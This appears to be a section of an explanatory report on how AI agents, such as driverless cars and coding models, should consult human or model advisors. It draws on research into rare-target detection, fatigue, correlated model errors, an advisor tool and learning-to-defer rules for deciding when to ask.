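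The usual explanation is that when nearly every case is harmless, people need stronger evidence before they report a danger, and they stop looking sooner. This produces more misses and fewer false alarms, as in the table, although the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

The radiologists may not have differed only in how much evidence they required. In the standard model of detection, the evidence for healthy and cancerous cases follows two normal curves of equal width. Under that model, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would raise false alarms from 20% to about 42%. The actual figure was 27%, so the radiologists may also have been better at telling the two kinds of case apart in the laboratory, although with only 50 cases of each kind, this could be chance. A designer can counter a high threshold by telling advisors to flag anything doubtful,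 but that instruction won't make them better at telling the cases apart.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection* describes a proposal by the psychologists Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff that some laboratory misses happen simply because people who keep giving the same answer press the wrong key out of habit. That explanation is less plausible for radiologists filing reports, but it could easily apply to an assistant who answers a long series of requests by clicking "Yes" or "No".

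Airport screeners show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice could explain part of this, since the screeners had already examined three sets before the fourth.

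*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests that had no comparison in which threats were more common, so it gives little indication of how much of the failure was due to rarity.

For an advisor, the relevant prevalence is the rate of danger among the requests. The hypothetical agent from the earlier sections would be wrong on 4% of all cases but on 60% of the cases it asks about, so its advisor would work in conditions closer to the laboratory session than to the clinic. An agent that asks for help whenever it is slightly unsure would send mostly harmless cases and create the low-prevalence effect in its advisor. For example, if most questions about a school bus's signals come from cars near parked buses with their lights off, the right answer is nearly always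 "No", and an assistant will come to expect it.

Even when dangers are common overall, people may miss a particular danger because it is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on research by Mitroff and Adam Biggs using data from about 200 million trials of Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage. Players were especially likely to miss the items that appeared least often. Mitroff points out that cancer may be present in 1% of cases while some of its signs are far rarer. Chance is an unlikely explanation with this much data, but the players were members of the public with nothing at stake.

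### Tired advisors

An advisor's reliability also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020). Specificity on mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged rose from about 17% to 28%. However, time of day is only an indirect measure of fatigue, and a drop in specificity doesn't show that radiologists missed more cancers.

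Records from clinical practice suggest that tiredness has a real but smaller effect. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of the images from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. The review also describes Hanna and colleagues' analysis of 2.9 million examinations, which found more major discrepancies with longer shifts and heavier workloads. In records like these, the busiest shifts may also bring the hardest cases, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of tiredness.

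Other results are less clear. Huhtanen and colleagues, in a correction to their 2023 study of X-rays for bone injuries, found no statistically significant increase in specialists' errors on evening or night shifts. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings from Norway's breast screening program and found that both true and false positives became less common later in a batch. In the workshop result, by contrast, false alarms increased. The Norwegian pattern looks more like the low-prevalence effect, as if readers become more reluctant to flag a case after many normal ones.

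A designer therefore can't assume that a tired advisor will be too cautious or too relaxed. These studies also don't show whether fatigue does more damage on rare cases than on common ones. Recording the time since the advisor's last break alongside each answer takes little effort and would let the designer check both points. Attention checks are no substitute for this record. Mou and colleagues found nine people labeling simple photographs who passed the official checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

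### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers of partly automated cars face nearly all of these difficulties at once. They rarely have to intervene, and when they do, it is after a long period in which nothing went wrong and with at most a few seconds' warning.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary object, either a car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed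 to act. An advisor watching a capable agent may also wrongly assume that the agent will handle the danger.

A direct request for help removes some of that doubt, but the person still needs time to understand the scene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. Drivers were slower when they had been using a handheld device or doing another visual task. They were faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, which suggests that studies with repeated takeovers underestimate how long a first takeover takes on a real road. A driver who takes over quickly may also still choose the wrong maneuver. A remote assistant can have more time to decide, because a stopped car can wait, as the one in Austin did.

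### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models don't get tired, and a designer can get advice from models made by several companies. The main concern with a model advisor is whether its errors overlap with the agent's. The errors of the small and large coding models that Shaikh tested overlapped considerably, and larger studies suggest that this is normal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made a similar count for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

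| Models compared | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models, HuggingFace leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, HELM leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |

The leaderboard baselines assume that a model that doesn't know the answer picks a wrong option at random. This makes the overlap in wrong answers look somewhat more worrying than it is, since some wrong options are tempting to people as well as models. The science-question baseline accounts for each model's tendency to pick certain options, but it is based on very few questions. Models also tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked the same question several times, so an agent couldn't detect these errors by checking whether the answers changed.

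Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the two models came from different companies and had different architectures. If a designer replaces a mediocre advisor with the best model available, the new advisor will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors that a capable agent also makes.

Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. Part of this correlation may be unavoidable. If two forecasters both give 50% to every event, their errors are identical, yet neither could have corrected the other. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how often one model could correct another's mistakes.

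### Does an advisor from another company help?

In Chen's measurements, using a model from another company reduced the overlap in errors only slightly. On a mix of test questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why a clear drop in the correlation between two models' errors may do little to reduce the errors they share. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors depend on each model's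 error rate as well as on the correlation, and a less correlated model may also be less accurate. Joint acceptance of false claims ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a designer gains much more by testing particular pairs than by following a rule about companies.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to shortlist candidates without an answer key. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, then ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program, which compresses two texts better together if they share patterns. They compared the results with those for shuffled versions of the same texts to remove the effects of length and character frequency. Models whose texts shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks,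 even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. When Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose groups of five models, those groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than the votes of other equally capable groups. The measure can help decide which pairs to test first, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace testing.

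All these studies use exam questions, factual claims or forecasts, and none separates rare and dangerous situations from ordinary ones. They show that models often fail together on hard questions. Shi and colleagues' comparison of human committees and models offers better evidence on whether this overlap is greater when an agent is about to do something harmful. In that comparison, the people caught many unsafe actions that the model had accepted.

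### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a commercial tool that lets a cheaper Claude model consult a stronger one during a task. The cheaper model, which Anthropic calls the executor, corresponds to the agent in this report and decides when to ask for advice.

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the agent asks for help by sending an empty request, so it can't phrase its own question. The system passes the advisor the full record of the task so far, including the instructions and the results the agent has seen. The advisor returns a plan or correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long, and the agent continues. This avoids badly worded questions, one of which may have contributed to the error in Austin. But the advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file or search the web to find something the agent overlooked outside the record.

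The largest published gain went to the weakest agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. With an advisor, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a programming test, and cost 11.9% less per task. These are different tests, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. The Sonnet comparison also changed more than the advisor, since Sonnet used extended thinking only when working alone and had special instructions only when it had an advisor.

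According to Anthropic's documentation, the benefit of advice shrinks as the agent's ability approaches the advisor's. The formula for the value of advice, e · q0 − (1 − e)(1 − q1), shows why. Suppose a weak agent would fail on 40% of requests, and an advisor corrects half of those failures but spoils 3% of the successes. Following the advice every time raises accuracy by 0.20 − 0.018, or about 18 percentage points. If a better agent would fail on only 10%, and the same advisor corrects a fifth of these harder cases, the change is 0.02 − 0.027, a loss of 0.7 points, even though the advisor's spoil rate is the same.

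An advisor can help an already good agent approach a stronger model's performance for less money. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Fable 5 as its advisor, came within 10% of Fable 5's own score on the programming test SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the price. This result doesn't show that the pair can handle cases on which the stronger model fails.

Advice also helps only if the agent asks for it at a useful time. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about seven points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where agents normally waited until at least their seventh turn to ask, success rates were three to four points lower when the reminder came on the second turn, perhaps because the advisor had little information then.

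The tool requires an advisor at least as capable as the agent. This rule excludes weaker advisors but does not address shared errors, and every available advisor is another Claude model. The limitation is greatest for the strongest agents. Claude Fable 5.2 can consult only Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as two packages of the same underlying model with different safeguards. A second copy may catch a slip in the first one's work, but it is unlikely to supply knowledge that was missing from the first one's training.

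## Preparing the advisor for rare cases

Before the first request, a designer can give the advisor practice on rare cases, improve how the agent asks, and add tools that help the advisor answer. Practice has the most evidence behind it, but it helps mostly with cases that resemble the ones people practiced.

### Emergencies that differ from the drill

Airline pilots train extensively for emergencies, so they are a good test of what practice can do. NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies unfolded as they do in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics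 Society.

The pilots had shown that they knew the right responses, so they probably lacked the ability to recognize which emergency they were in. Geven says that the usual drills leave out this step. An assistant for driverless cars could have the same gap. Someone who knows what a car must do at a school bus's stop arm may still fail to recognize one that is partly hidden behind a truck. A training course that announces a school bus before each clip would never reveal the problem.

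Casner advises varying the drills and sometimes taking people by surprise. Another simulator experiment tested this with 20 airline pilots, who practiced engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar light aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the failures came in mixed order with different timing and wind. Each group flew 14 practice runs. All 20 pilots then faced a new combination, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

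Even with such small groups, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. But the two groups did about equally well on a different kind of failure that nobody had practiced, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit there, and because the tests came straight after the practice, we don't know how long any benefit lasts.

A designer should therefore vary the examples within each kind of danger and cover as many kinds as possible. Some dangers will be missing from any list, and for those it may help to train people on what is normal. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items instead of weapons, and could then search simulated bags effectively. An advisor trained this way might not know what an odd object is, but could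 still tell the agent to stop.

### Adding artificial dangers to ordinary work

Training before the job doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more dangers when dangers are rare. The effect comes from the mix of cases people see on the job, so researchers have tried changing that mix. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was artificial.

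*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 25 of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the original 25 displays, with no increase in false alarms.

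In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse held for added Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often, and didn't inspect more items overall. Adding school buses to an assistant's queue would therefore probably do little to help the assistant notice a police officer's hand signal. Becker and colleagues point out that real dangers are more varied than letters, and that a mixed set of weapons might prepare people for weapons in general, but nobody has shown this yet.

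Short sessions with many targets are an alternative. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a threat. At intervals, they searched 40 extra bags, half of them with threats, and received feedback. This removed the extra misses on the rare threats but increased false alarms, so participants had become more willing to report a threat but no better at telling threats from harmless items. In later experiments with professional baggage screeners and cervical cancer screeners, such sessions improved that ability as well. The effect of a session wears off within a few dozen cases.

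To avoid this fading, Chen and Howe added targets continuously, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. They compared one reader working this way with *double reading*, where two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. Both methods required about the same amount of work. With images that imitated tumors, the added targets led to more detections and more false alarms, while participants' ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that their method was not worth a clinical trial. Their participants were young volunteers, so radiologists might respond differently.

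More false alarms would be a good trade for some advisors. In breast screening, a false alarm sends a healthy woman for further tests, but if an empty car has already stopped behind a school bus, wrongly telling it to stay there delays it by about a minute.

### What inserted cases can measure

A designer can also use inserted cases to monitor the advisor. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million artificial threats and 728 screeners. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more artificial threats also did better in the covert tests, and a score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of success.

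The scores were too high, though. By the last year and a half, screeners were finding about 90% of the artificial threats, but over the four years they found only 79% of the items in covert tests. Some artificial images look unrealistic, and screeners may have learned to recognize images they had seen before. Scores on inserted cases are therefore better for comparing advisors than for predicting how many real dangers they will catch. The designer has to replace the cases regularly, starting with the easy ones.

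It took about 100 artificial threats per person to separate strong screeners from weak ones moderately well. The airport added these threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener would see 100 in roughly 3,400 bags. At the same rate, an assistant who answers 50 requests a day would need about 69 working days, or more than three months, to receive 100 artificial requests.

### When feedback does harm

Telling advisors after every case whether they were right can make them miss more rare cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were considerably more reluctant to report rare targets in experiments that gave feedback after each case, probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was there, which teaches people to expect none. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

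The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference is also not a reason to withhold feedback, because people need it to learn which cues matter. They can learn this from feedback on inserted cases without getting the misleading impression that danger never comes.

Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a larger reward than common ones, though rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

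### What driverless car companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's 2026 investigation shows how little is public about the preparation of working advisors. His office asked seven companies about their remote assistants' qualifications, location and connection delays. Only Waymo had assistants overseas. Half of its assistants work there, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driver's license, not a US one. At the other companies, every assistant had a US license, except for a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.

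The senator's office treats the US license as a basic safety requirement. The license does at least show that someone has passed a test on US road rules. But the pilots in Casner's experiment also had the right qualifications, and a written test measures recognition even less than a simulator drill does. A missing license is also unlikely to explain the wrong answer in Austin, since that assistant was in Michigan.

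Average one-way connection delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's average was 100 milliseconds longer for its overseas assistants than for those in the US. May Mobility, which had one of the fastest averages, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox gave 333. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures. None of these delays includes the time an assistant needs to understand the scene, which is likely to be much longer. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard for remote assistance, where the car does its own steering and braking. (Tesla is an exception, since its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.)

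All seven companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the advice would make a car hit something it can see, but less so when the car is asking because it can't interpret the scene. The Austin car did follow the wrong answer.

### Writing a better request

The Waymo car's question in Austin was leading and covered two things at once. It would be safer to ask separately what the vehicle is, whether its lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out. An assistant who sees the bus but not the lights could then tell the car which part of the scene was in doubt.

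Laboratory results confirm that the wording of a question affects how often people miss targets. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced "Is the target there?" with a request to pick the item that most resembled the target. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when a target was present, people often picked it. But the new question forces people to pick something even when there is no target. A later experiment therefore also asked whether the chosen item was the target, and the effect returned. So an assistant could reliably point to the most suspicious vehicle in a scene and still wrongly dismiss it.

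More time helps only if the advisor spends it on the problem. Forcing people to wait before answering prevents some slips in easy searches, as Chen and Howe note, but it doesn't prevent misses in difficult ones. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that a startling event can impair people's thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. A remote assistant at a desk is less likely to be startled than a pilot in danger, so surprise is a closer comparison. Diarra and colleagues find that the further an event departs from expectations, the longer people need to reassess it.

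The agent can help by including a deadline in the request. A car that has stopped safely could give the assistant two minutes, while a car blocking a junction might allow ten seconds. Without a deadline, an assistant under pressure to answer quickly will probably treat both cases alike.

The advisor also needs to see the evidence itself, preferably a recording of the last several seconds as well as the current image. If the agent sends only the part of the picture it considers important, the advisor can't correct a mistake about what is important.

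### Letting the advisor say "I don't know"

An advisor who has to answer "Yes" or "No" will sometimes guess, and the agent can't tell a guess from knowledge. Allowing "I don't know" lets the advisor warn the agent that the advice is unreliable. The senator's findings don't cover whether remote assistants have this option.

Having the option is not enough if the scoring discourages its use. Suppose an advisor gets one point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets nothing for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

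p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 9, the advisor should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, while with k = 0, which just counts right answers, it should always guess. A company that also rewards short handling times encourages guessing even more, because admitting doubt often takes longer.

The penalty can depend on the answer. Wrongly saying that a bus's signals are off could lead to a child's death, so it deserves a far larger penalty than wrongly saying they are on. Advisors may also misjudge their own certainty. The designer can test this by inserting cases that nobody could settle from the available picture, where the correct response is "I don't know".

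### When an AI aid misleads the advisor

Giving the advisor an AI tool may not make up for its lack of practice. Orenstein (2024), in *Proceed With Caution*, interviewed researchers who had tested AI assistance with 140 radiologists, 15 diagnostic tasks and 324 patient cases. The tool, CheXpert, was the older of the two AI systems in the chest X-ray comparison described earlier. It was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, but its help improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

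The harm came mainly from wrong predictions, some of which led radiologists to do worse than they would have alone. Years of practice, specializing in chest imaging and earlier experience with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, so a designer can't safely assume that senior advisors will resist a bad suggestion. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic expects AI to help generalists and confuse specialists, as he says older computer aids for mammography did, but the experiment gives his view little support, at least for chest X-rays.

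Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, recommends testing each radiologist with the particular tool. Raym Geis, a radiologist in Colorado, objects that hospitals can barely monitor such tools across a whole institution, let alone for each person. His objection is weaker when the advisor already receives inserted cases, because the designer can show the aid on some of them and hide it on others.

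Rajpurkar also suggests training on the tool's mistakes. Radiologists would see cases where the tool may be wrong, write down their reasons for trusting or distrusting it, and only then learn the answer. The study did not test this training. Casner's results suggest that the training should cover many kinds of mistakes, or radiologists may learn to recognize only the ones in the course.

### An aid that repeats the agent's answer

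The risk is greatest when the aid uses the agent's own model. The agent asks for help because its answer may be wrong, and the aid then shows the advisor the same answer. If the advisor accepts it, the agent gets its own answer back and may treat it as confirmation.

Suppose the advisor adopts the aid's answer on a share a of cases, whatever it would have thought alone, and the aid is right on a share r of the cases the agent gets wrong. The rescue rate changes from q0 to

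(1 − a)q0 + a · r.

The aid raises the rescue rate only if r is greater than q0, that is, if it corrects the agent's errors more often than the unaided advisor does. An aid that always repeats the agent's answer has r = 0, so it can only lower the rescue rate. It lowers the spoil rate by the same proportion, so the whole benefit of asking is multiplied by 1 − a.

An ordinary accuracy test can hide this loss. In the made-up example of 1,000 cases, the advisor is right on 950 and would correct 17 of the agent's 40 errors. If the advisor copied such an aid half the time, it would be right on about 955 cases, because copying would prevent half of its mistakes on cases the agent gets right. But it would correct only eight or nine of the agent's errors. On the 50 requests, always following the advice would add one right answer instead of two. The assisted committees in Shi and colleagues' study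 showed a similar pattern.

A safer aid provides information the agent didn't have, such as the live location of school buses or the text of the local traffic law. Even a tool that seems neutral can pass on the agent's blind spots, for example if the agent's model decides which part of the image to enlarge. If the designer wants to show the advisor the agent's answer, the advisor can record its own answer first. This takes a little longer, but the agent receives at least one opinion that its own model hasn't influenced, and the designer can see how often the aid changes a right answer into a wrong one.

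## Deciding when to ask

After measuring and preparing the advisor, a designer still has to give the agent a rule for when to send a request. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure would send the same requests to an expert and to someone who guesses, because that rule doesn't depend on the advisor's ability.

### Asking whenever confidence is low

Researchers call this *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, whose work on classifiers that can decline to answer dates from 1957. Suppose an error costs L, a request costs a fee γ, and the agent has a chance b of being right. Acting alone then costs (1 − b)L on average. A request is worth its fee if γ is smaller than that, which means if

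b < 1 − γ/L.

If an error is four times as bad as a request, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimizes expected loss, provided the agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

The derivation has no term for a wrong answer from the advisor. This is reasonable in the accompanying experiments, where the human's own decision defines the right answer, such as which of two films a user would rate more highly, but not for questions of fact, such as whether a school bus has its lights on. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) similarly object to a constant penalty for asking because it leaves out the quality of the expert.

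The made-up advisor from the earlier sections had a rescue rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 35% on the requests it received. If the fee is 5% of the cost of an error, an agent following Chow's rule asks whenever it is less than 95% sure. An agent that is 80% sure would then pay to replace its own answer with the advisor's, which lowers its chance of being right from 80% to 58% (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.65).

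### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and an advisor's. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In their tests, a system trained this way adapted to the advisor's strengths and weaknesses, which made it more accurate than a system that handed over the same share of cases without considering the advisor.

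Let x be a case, y the right answer, h(x) the agent's answer and m the advisor's. The agent asks if r(x) = 1 and answers alone if r(x) = 0. The error rate of the whole system is the average of

(1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first part counts the agent's errors when it acts alone, and the second counts the advisor's errors when the agent asks. The lowest possible error rate comes from asking exactly when

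P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x).

The agent should defer when the advisor's chance of being right on this case is higher than the chance that the most likely answer is correct, given what the agent can see. For example, an agent that is 60% sure about an X-ray should defer to a radiologist who is right on 70% of X-rays like this one, but not to one who is right on 50%, whatever the radiologist's average accuracy over all X-rays.

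A neural network can't learn directly from this error rate, because a small change in the network usually leaves the count of errors unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a smooth replacement in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The network gives a score to each possible answer and one more score to the option of asking. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. As Mou and colleagues write it, the loss on one training case is

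−log s(y) − 1[m = y] · log s(ask),

where s(y) is the share of the right answer and s(ask) is the share of asking.

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is large when the right answer has a small share, so training raises that share. The second term does the same for asking, but only on cases where the advisor was right. If the advisor was wrong, the second term disappears, and the only way to reduce the loss is to move share from asking to the right answer. The two terms compete because the shares must add up to 1.

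Suppose that, among many cases that look alike, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time and the advisor is right 80%. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these rates, which gives the answer a share of 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and asking a share of 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. The agent picks the option with the largest share, so it asks, which is also the choice under the best rule.

This agreement with the best rule holds for a flexible enough network with enough data, but it can fail badly for simple models. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem that a pair of linear rules, one for answering and one for asking, could solve without error. Every earlier method they tested failed to find a good pair. They also proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair much better than guessing, assuming NP ≠ RP, a widely held conjecture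 in complexity theory. They proposed an exact solver for moderately sized problems and a new loss that works on problems of this kind.

Training an agent to answer and to decide when to ask at the same time lets it specialize in cases the advisor gets wrong. But the agent may stay poor at the cases it learns to hand over, which it must handle alone if the advisor is unavailable. Training the agent to answer first, then estimating its error rate and the advisor's to decide when to ask, avoids this problem but gives up the specialization. The second approach is probably safer for an agent that has to keep working during lost connections and night shifts.

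### Deriving an asking rule

The best rule above ignores the fee. To include it, we can apply the earlier formula for the value of advice to a single case. If the agent has a chance b of being right, following the advice changes the chance of a right answer by (1 − b)q0 − b(1 − q1). An error costs L, so asking is worth the fee γ when

(1 − b)q0 − b(1 − q1) > γ/L.

Solving for b gives the threshold below which the agent should ask:

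b < (q0 − γ/L) / (q0 + 1 − q1).

For the two coding models measured earlier, q0 = 0.557 and q1 = 0.963. If the penalty for a request is 5% of the penalty for an error, the small model should ask when b is below 0.507/0.594, or about 0.85.

Shaikh derives a simpler threshold, q − γ/L, by assuming that the advisor has the same accuracy q on every task. The large model's overall accuracy was 80.9%, which puts this threshold at 0.76. The small model would therefore handle some tasks alone that it should have handed over. On tasks where the small model's chance of success is 0.1, the simpler rule instead overestimates the gain from asking. It gives a gain of 0.809 − 0.1 = 0.71, when the actual gain is 0.9 × 0.557 − 0.1 × 0.037 = 0.50.

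At a low fee this overestimate is harmless, since asking pays either way. At higher fees it isn't, as the thresholds for the same two models show:

| Fee as a share of the cost of an error | Chow's rule | Constant accuracy of 80.9% | Separate rescue and spoil rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.21 | Never ask |

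The last row holds because the gain from asking is largest at b = 0, where it equals q0. If the rescue rate is below γ/L, asking is never worth the fee, however unsure the agent is. With a fee of 5% of L, this rules out asking on any kind of case where the advisor corrects fewer than one in 20 of the agent's errors. An agent that follows Chow's rule would send the advisor every such case on which it is less than 95% sure.

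Asking can be a mistake even when the stakes are high. As L grows, the fee becomes negligible and Chow's threshold rises towards 1, but the threshold that uses both rates rises only to q0/(q0 + 1 − q1), which is 0.94 for the coding models and 0.46 for the made-up advisor. An agent that is 60% sure should therefore not replace its answer with the made-up advisor's, even if a life is at risk and requests are free.

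For simplicity, the rule assumes that the agent follows whatever answer it gets, that all errors are equally bad, and that the agent cannot stop. It also uses the same two rates at every level of confidence, although the advisor may well share the errors that the agent makes with confidence. A designer with enough data can measure the rates separately for low, medium and high confidence.

### Asking now or working a little longer

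An agent that writes code or plans a route can also begin the work and ask later, when it has a better idea of whether it will succeed. Shaikh treats this as a problem of when to stop. At each step, the agent can hand the task over or accept a small penalty to continue and see more evidence.

An agent that compares asking now only with finishing alone tends to ask too early. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent using this rule handed over 62% of all tasks at the first step, after seeing only one piece of evidence about whether it would succeed. It handed over 68% in total, and 93.4% of answers were right. With a rule that also accounted for what later steps might reveal, the agent handed over 40% of tasks, 96.0% of answers were right, and the cost per task was lower.

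Failures of the real coding models were also hard to predict early. Between a task the small model went on to solve and one it went on to fail, Shaikh's estimate gave the solved task the higher chance of success 51% of the time at the start of the answer, no better than guessing, and 76% of the time at the end. Waiting therefore produces better-informed requests. It is safe for a program that only drafts code, since a bad draft does no harm until someone runs it. A moving car has much less time to collect evidence before its actions make matters worse.

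### Estimating accuracy where examples are scarce

All these rules except Chow's require the advisor's accuracy on the case at hand, which designers know least about when the case is unusual and dangerous. Learning to defer requires training cases with both the advisor's answer and the right answer, and Mozannar and colleagues point out that such cases are expensive to collect.

If one case in 10,000 is of a certain dangerous kind, a training set of 50,000 cases would contain about five. If the agent fails on all five and the advisor rescues three, the 95% confidence interval for the rescue rate runs from about 15% to 95%. With a 5% fee and the coding models' spoil rate, the threshold for asking could then be between 0.53 and 0.91.

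A very unsure agent can still decide whether to ask. At b = 0.2, asking is worthwhile at both ends of that interval. The uncertainty matters more when requests are burdensome, when the agent is fairly confident, or when the spoil rate is equally uncertain. A cautious designer could calculate the gain with the most pessimistic and the most optimistic plausible rates, and treat the agent as having no reliable advice if asking is worthwhile under one set of rates but not the other.

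A neural network does not do this by itself. Five cases in 50,000 hardly affect its training loss, so it estimates the advisor's accuracy from more common cases that look similar. If the network represents a partly hidden stop arm much like a parked bus, and assistants are nearly always right about parked buses, it will predict a reliable answer about the stop arm too. It will then send the request because it overestimates the assistants' accuracy, and it will give their reply too much weight.

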